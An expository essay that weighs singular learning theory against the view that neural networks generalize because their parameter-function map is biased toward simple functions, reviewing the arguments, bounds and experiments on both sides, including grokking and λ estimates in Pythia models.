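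The analytic loss x²y² has the same valleys as this one, so the two can be compared on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1. Of the settings with min(|x|,|y|) below 0.0001, about 10 per cent by area lie within 0.1 of the origin on both axes, and this share stays the same as the threshold shrinks. For settings with |xy| below 0.0001, the share is about 55 per cent. The posterior therefore concentrates near the crossing for the analytic loss but not for the other, as Skalse argued.

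But in the analytic case, the share near the origin becomes large only with an enormous amount of data. A bound of 0.0001 on |xy| is a bound of 10⁻⁸ on the loss, which corresponds to roughly 100 million observations. The share is only about 18 per cent with 10,000 observations and reaches 90 per cent at about 10³⁹ observations. It grows this slowly because λ is ½ everywhere on the axes, and only the multiplicity, which has a much weaker effect, is higher at the origin.

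The ReLU part of the objection is weaker. A network with a single ReLU unit, a·max(0, bx), learning the zero function on inputs symmetric about zero, has a loss proportional to a²b². This loss is analytic even though ReLU is not. Valleys in a network's loss often cross because weights multiply one another, and multiplication does not produce Skalse's minimum.

### Which terms are larger

In 2026, commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* returned to the question of sample size. A sceptic wrote that the infinite-data limit is "the opposite of overparametrized" and an odd setting for studying how learners guess correctly from little data. A defender of SLT replied that much of the theory concerns the difference between the average loss and the loss on a finite sample, and that physicists and statisticians routinely use asymptotic expansions at finite sizes.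 The defender granted that at any given sample size, the terms the theory treats as minor could be the larger ones.

The sceptic took the crux to be whether, for two functions that fit the data equally well, the difference in posterior probability comes mostly from the terms SLT treats as leading. The sceptic guessed that networks usually generalize correctly at sample sizes well below the point where those terms dominate, was more confident of this for very wide networks, and invited the defender to register the opposite guess. The sceptic also described a learner that accepts any parameter setting whose outputs come within a fixed precision of the training labels, so that the acceptable settings fill a region of positive volume. Shrinking the tolerance further does not reduce that volume, so the exponent in the volume law is zero for every such solution, and the choice between functions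 depends only on prior volume.

In large networks the neglected terms can be very large. Suppose the constant in the volume law gives one of two solutions a 1 per cent advantage for each of 500,000 parameters. The total advantage is then a factor of about e^4,975. With 50,000 observations, log n is 10.8, so the other solution needs a λ lower by about 460 to make up for it. Since λ can be as high as 250,000 here, a gap of 460 is not far-fetched, and this arithmetic cannot settle the matter without measurements.

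Vaintrob has made the most detailed case that SLT describes only one regime of Bayesian learning. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theorems hold for any fixed network once n is large enough, but argues that "large enough" may mean exponentially large in the number of parameters. The other difficulty is that small changes to the loss can remove exact singularities. Adding 0.000001·(a² + b²) to the cross-shaped loss a²b², for example, leaves the centre as the only setting with zero loss and raises λ from ½ to 1, as in a regular model. But up to about a million observations the learner behaves almost as if λ were still ½, so the exact λ does not reflect the degeneracy that matters in practice.

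Vaintrob's practical example is approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. SLT gives a definite prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions) are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In real networks, most singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power of their position when sorted by size, with no gap between small and large. Vaintrob reports that SLT then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though the post leaves out most of the calculation. Vaintrob also discusses networks trained to add numbers modulo a prime, citing a theory that treats each neuron's weights as a draw from a common distribution. That theory agreed with experiments, and its leading term does not come from a region around any singularity.

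*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* contains the clearest test. Vaintrob studied a network with one input, 128 tanh units and 256 weights as it learned the zero function. He split the network's output into components of increasing order k, whose squared sizes fall roughly as e^(−π√k). A component affects learning only once the number of observations, n, exceeds about e^(π√k), so only a few components matter at any realistic n, and these limit the measurable value of λ. Vaintrob gave the true λ as 64, which the measured value could not approach before about 10²¹ observations. In a sampling experiment, the measured value grew with the square of log n, as this analysis suggests, although Vaintrob warned that such sampling is delicate.

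A commenter pointed out that the true λ is much lower than 64. Watanabe had sent Vaintrob the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it. A direct volume calculation puts λ at no more than about 5.7. At a million observations, about ten components matter, which by Vaintrob's reasoning caps the measured value at about 5, so the argument no longer shows an astronomical gap for this network. Vaintrob maintained that the basic problem remains. This is true for wide enough networks, because λ in this example grows roughly with the square root of the width, while the number of components that matter grows only with the square of log n. The commenter accepted this but noted that it depends on λ growing with width, and in a two-layer linear network it doesn't. Where the gap exists, the measured λ is below the true one, so the network learns the zero function from less data than the singularity alone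 would suggest.

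## Parameter-function map or loss geometry: the arguments and the evidence

Skalse's own explanation does not depend on a large-sample limit, because it concerns the prior probability of whole functions. He argues that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes a particular function f with probability very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. He adds that training with SGD is roughly like drawing parameters at random, not too far from the origin, until a setting fits the training data. A trained network will therefore probably compute a simple function, even though it could compute many complex ones that fit equally well.

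Skalse claimed only that the networks' bias mostly correlates with Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), on typical problems. He did not mean K(f) literally, since nobody can compute it. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* he wrote that if SLT has to assume such a bias in the parameter-function map, and also that low λ is linked to simplicity, then "the machinery of SLT is no longer needed".

### Random networks and trained networks

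In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the bias by sampling up to ten billion random parameter settings of a small network and counting how often each function came up. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. It can express nearly all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions on its 128 possible inputs.

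A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. On the fitted curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. The curve spans 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which stands in for K(f) and measures how far a simple algorithm can compress the list of 128 outputs. Other measures of simplicity, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, also correlated with probability, so the experiment does not identify which kind of simplicity networks are biased towards. Skalse guesses that, for fully connected networks, it is something close to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit.

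Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse, tested the claim about SGD in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images from about a million random starting points, stopping each run when the network first classified every training image correctly. They then recorded how it labelled 100 test images and treated each of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns of labels as a different function. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, using a Gaussian process that matches a Bayesian network exactly only at infinite width.

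The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Other optimizers, architectures and datasets gave similar correlations. But the comparison covers only functions common enough to turn up in the samples, and it is a conjecture that the agreement extends to rarer ones.

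Skalse relied on these results when he rejected the common complaint that SLT models Bayesian learners instead of SGD. Murfet thought the gap between the two was probably larger than Skalse did. Vaintrob called the distinction much more important than many people realize, and gave the example of networks trained on addition modulo a prime, which sometimes memorize instead of finding the general rule. Skalse answered that the memorizing solution has some posterior probability, so it should sometimes appear, and asked whether its frequency was far from what the theory predicts.

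Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only after much more training, is harder for Skalse to explain. The parameter-function map and the data stay the same throughout, so the early and late functions cannot both be typical samples from the same posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on the digits after 64 more passes through the data, but on that task the network generalizes as soon as it fits the training data.

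None of this shows that the simplicity bias causes good generalization, since some other property of networks could be responsible. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) therefore varied the bias by changing the size of the random initial weights, since larger weights weaken it in deep tanh networks. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a Boolean function and tested them on the other 64. The standard deviation that sets the size of the initial weights was either 1 or 8. On simple target functions, the networks with large initial weights did significantly worse. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

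Even with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With small weights, the bias toward simple functions nearly cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With large weights, the bias is too weak to cancel it, so a random network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

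This experiment is the best evidence for Skalse's explanation, but it changed the prior over parameters, not the map. It therefore supports his fuller statement, that inductive bias comes from the map and the prior together, over his shorthand that the map explains generalization. It also shows a limit of λ. Both priors are smooth and positive everywhere, so a given target has the same λ under both, but the networks generalize very differently from 64 examples depending on the prior.

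### What the coding argument leaves open

Valle Pérez and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect the bias, and a commenter on Skalse's post spelled out a simple version of it. One can describe a function f by first describing the map and then pointing to the region of parameter space that produces f. Each bit of the pointer halves the space, so pointing to a region with a share P(f) of the space takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The shortest description of f is no longer than this one, apart from a constant. If the map takes K(M) bits to describe, then

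P(f) ≤ 2^(K(M) − K(f)),

again up to a constant factor. Complex functions must therefore have low prior probability under any simple map.

The commenter objected that "any simple map" includes the maps of poor learners, such as ordinary polynomial fitting. The inequality is only an upper bound, so it prevents complex functions from being likely but does not make simple functions likely. Skalse's fifteen-parameter polynomial satisfies it too. The commenter argued that researchers need to explain why networks have fewer "blind spots" (simple functions given little prior probability) than other models. Networks do have some, since a feed-forward network cannot easily express a short program that contains a loop.

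The objection succeeds against the coding argument, and the argument's proponents grant the objection's premise. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that the bound shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, notes that the bound would hold even if every function were equally likely. The same bound also applies to the tanh networks that generalized well and those that did not. The evidence that networks are biased is therefore mainly experimental. Proofs cover only special cases, such as a theorem Louis mentions, which shows that the bias of infinitely wide ReLU networks towards functions that give most inputs the same label grows with every added layer.

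*Neural Redshift* (2024) narrows down the source of the bias by comparing the functions that different architectures compute with random weights. Simplicity bias depends on components such as ReLU activations, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the values inside a layer). Other designs favour more complex functions, so simplicity bias is not a property of neural networks in general.

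This is consistent with Skalse's view that much of the bias exists before training starts. When a commenter raised activation functions, Skalse replied that they are part of the parameter-function map. That is correct, but it means "the map of neural networks" covers many maps with different biases, and an explanation has to show what ReLU does that other activations do not. SLT has the same gap, because λ can reflect the difference between two activation functions only after someone has calculated or measured it for both.

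### Symmetries at particular settings

Hoogland thought that geometry could supply the missing explanation. He objected to Skalse's polynomial because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space, apart from some extra freedom where a coefficient is zero. One can always double one factor of a product and halve another without changing the product. He was again more interested in symmetries that exist only at particular parameter settings.

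His example is a ReLU network with one input, which computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces rotate until they lie on the same line, the boundary between them disappears from the function. The hidden boundary can then slide along the line without changing the function, until it reaches the next boundary. A function with fewer visible pieces leaves more boundaries free to slide, so simpler functions have more of this local freedom. Hoogland expected the same of other building blocks of algorithms, such as conditional statements, loops and composition.

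A small calculation supports the example. Let each hidden unit contribute a·max(0, x − c), so that it bends the function at c by an amount a. If the true function has a bend there, the data determine both a and c, and the unit adds 1 to λ. If the function needs no such bend, a can be zero. The unit then has no effect, so in this shallow network c can move freely, even past the bends of other units, and the unit adds at most ½. Here a lower λ does go with a simpler function, meaning one with fewer pieces, because of a feature of real networks. But the argument still depends on the parameter-function map.

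Hoogland then compared the choice of architecture to the choice of programming language in Kolmogorov complexity, which changes all description lengths by at most a constant. He conjectured that the learning coefficients of two model classes for the same data are related in a similar way. Skalse asked whether this was trivially true, since the learning coefficient has a minimum and a maximum in every class. Hoogland replied that he was looking for a form of universality. In physics, many microscopic details of a system have no effect on its large-scale behaviour near a critical point, and its symmetries determine which details matter. If neural networks behave similarly, most details of the parameter-function map don't affect what they learn, and studying the map could be a distraction. Hoogland agreed, though, that the map determines the symmetries.

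Skalse answered that architectures visibly generalize in different ways. For example, fully connected networks generalize differently from convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter across an image, and recurrent networks generalize differently from transformers. He attributed these differences to the architectures' parameter-function maps and thought that changing the optimizer usually matters much less.

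The experiments in a paper Skalse co-wrote give this ranking little support. On pictures of clothing, the average error was 2.11 per cent for a fully connected network, 2.25 per cent for a convolutional one and 1.96 per cent for a convolutional one with max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch. On the digits, replacing SGD with the optimizer Adagrad and training for longer reduced the error from 1.88 to 1.53 per cent, which is about as large as the differences between architectures. Changing the loss function and the scaling of the inputs raised the error to 2.63 per cent. These results do not refute Skalse, because the tasks are easy and have 100 test images each, and architectures could differ more on harder problems.

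Hoogland's most ambitious suggestion was that the loss landscape might already contain everything relevant to generalization. Skalse first replied that with unlimited data the landscape determines the parameter-function map, then withdrew this except for a special case. He was right to withdraw it, because different functions can have the same loss. For example, if the true function is zero and the inputs are symmetric about zero, x and x³ can be scaled to have equal loss, so the loss alone does not determine which function a parameter setting computes.

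### Volume and how fast it shrinks

Vaintrob told Skalse that his explanation was "very close to the definition of RLCT". Both accounts do measure how hard it is to find a solution by drawing parameters at random. In Skalse's account, the difficulty in bits of finding a function f is log₂(1/P(f)), which is roughly K(f). In SLT, the difficulty of getting within t of the minimum loss is log₂(1/V(t)), which grows like λ log₂(1/t) for small t.

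But Skalse's quantity measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, while λ, as Murfet had stressed, is only the rate at which that difficulty rises with the required precision. One solution can therefore be much easier to find than another with the same λ. Vaintrob allowed for this difference, adding that the right quantity might be a finite-order approximation to λ. He also doubted that a function's complexity matters much to how a network learns. Skalse disagreed, because he thinks human expectations about real problems largely follow computational complexity, so any explanation of generalization must connect networks to it.

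Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the company Goodfire AI, proved a bound in *From SLT to AIT* (2025) that uses the cost itself. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of description lengths such as K(f). The bound concerns a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a finite region of parameter space, and it takes three steps:

1. Choose any parameter setting w* and a tolerance ε. Let C be the cost in bits of randomly drawing a setting whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input.
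2. These settings hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives n observed labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them.
3. The learner's total loss on the n labels, in bits, is therefore at most the loss of w* plus nε + C.

For example, if C is 1,000 bits at ε = 0.001, then over 50,000 examples the learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most 1,050 bits, or 0.021 bits per example.

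The bound holds for any n and does not require the inputs to come from one distribution, so it avoids Skalse's objection to large-sample theorems. Bushnaq presents it as covering generalization to new kinds of input. But it limits only the total loss, so nearly all of the 1,000 bits could fall on the first examples after the inputs change. C is also defined more strictly than the corresponding quantity in SLT, because the match must hold on every input and not just on average. It is an open question whether C grows like a constant times log(1/ε), as the SLT quantity does.

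The bound brings SLT closer to Skalse's position, since a solution's volume now matters rather than λ. But the bound does not show that simple functions have large volumes in networks. Bushnaq points out that a family of polynomials also meets its assumptions.

For computer programs, the link between freedom and simplicity can be proved. If every program occupies 1,000 bits and a function needs only 100 of them, the other 900 can take any value, so at least a fraction 2^(−100) of all programs compute that function. Bushnaq thought the same was probably not true of arbitrary neural network architectures. A proof ran into difficulty even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general-purpose computer. A large negative bias can switch off an unused ReLU unit, but its other weights are only partly free, because large enough values would switch it on again.

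### Measuring λ in trained networks

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ tracks description length in practice. They used Pythia language models, which have published training checkpoints, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they took random steps in parameter space near the trained values and measured the average rise in loss. Separately, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. The two measurements had a linear relationship over a large range of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits left out some checkpoints.

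This is good evidence that estimates of λ measure something real in large models, and it supports Murfet's reading of λ as an information cost. It does not show that models with a low λ generalize better. Both λ and the number of values needed rose as the models improved during training. The threshold, a rise in loss of 0.5, is also far from the limit of tiny increases in which theorists define λ. At that threshold, the model gives the correct next token about 40 per cent less probability on average. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true λ.

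Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect the local learning coefficient to generalization without assuming a Bayesian learner. They prove that twice the coefficient is at least the number of directions in which the loss curves upward at a local minimum. They also prove that, near a parameter setting that minimizes the error on new data, the coefficient limits the number of distinguishable loss functions, which controls the gap between training and test error. This second result assumes that the model can represent the truth and that training ends close to such a setting, so it does not explain how a network reaches one.

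Grokking allows a more direct test, because a single network passes from a solution that generalizes badly to one that generalizes well, with nearly the same training loss. Skalse had said he would not be surprised if SLT explained it well. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied addition modulo a prime p in networks with one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs. They argue that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with higher λ to a generalizing one with lower λ.

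Their formulas do not establish this. For the generalizing solution, λ is ½K(3p − 1) in the generic case, and for the memorizing one it lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. In their main experiment, where p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is therefore 80,896 for generalizing and at most 27,136 for memorizing, although the claim requires it to be lower for generalizing. Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower value if the generalizing solution effectively uses fewer units, but it would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 for its λ to fall below even the upper limit for memorizing. The formulas also count different parameters, since the one for memorizing treats the hidden weights as frozen.

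The measurements by Cullen and colleagues are more convincing. They estimated λ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 random starts, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly moved. This supports the geometric side more than the compression results do, because λ fell within one network as generalization improved. But λ is a poor guide to generalization across networks. Its final value grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width they tried eventually generalized.
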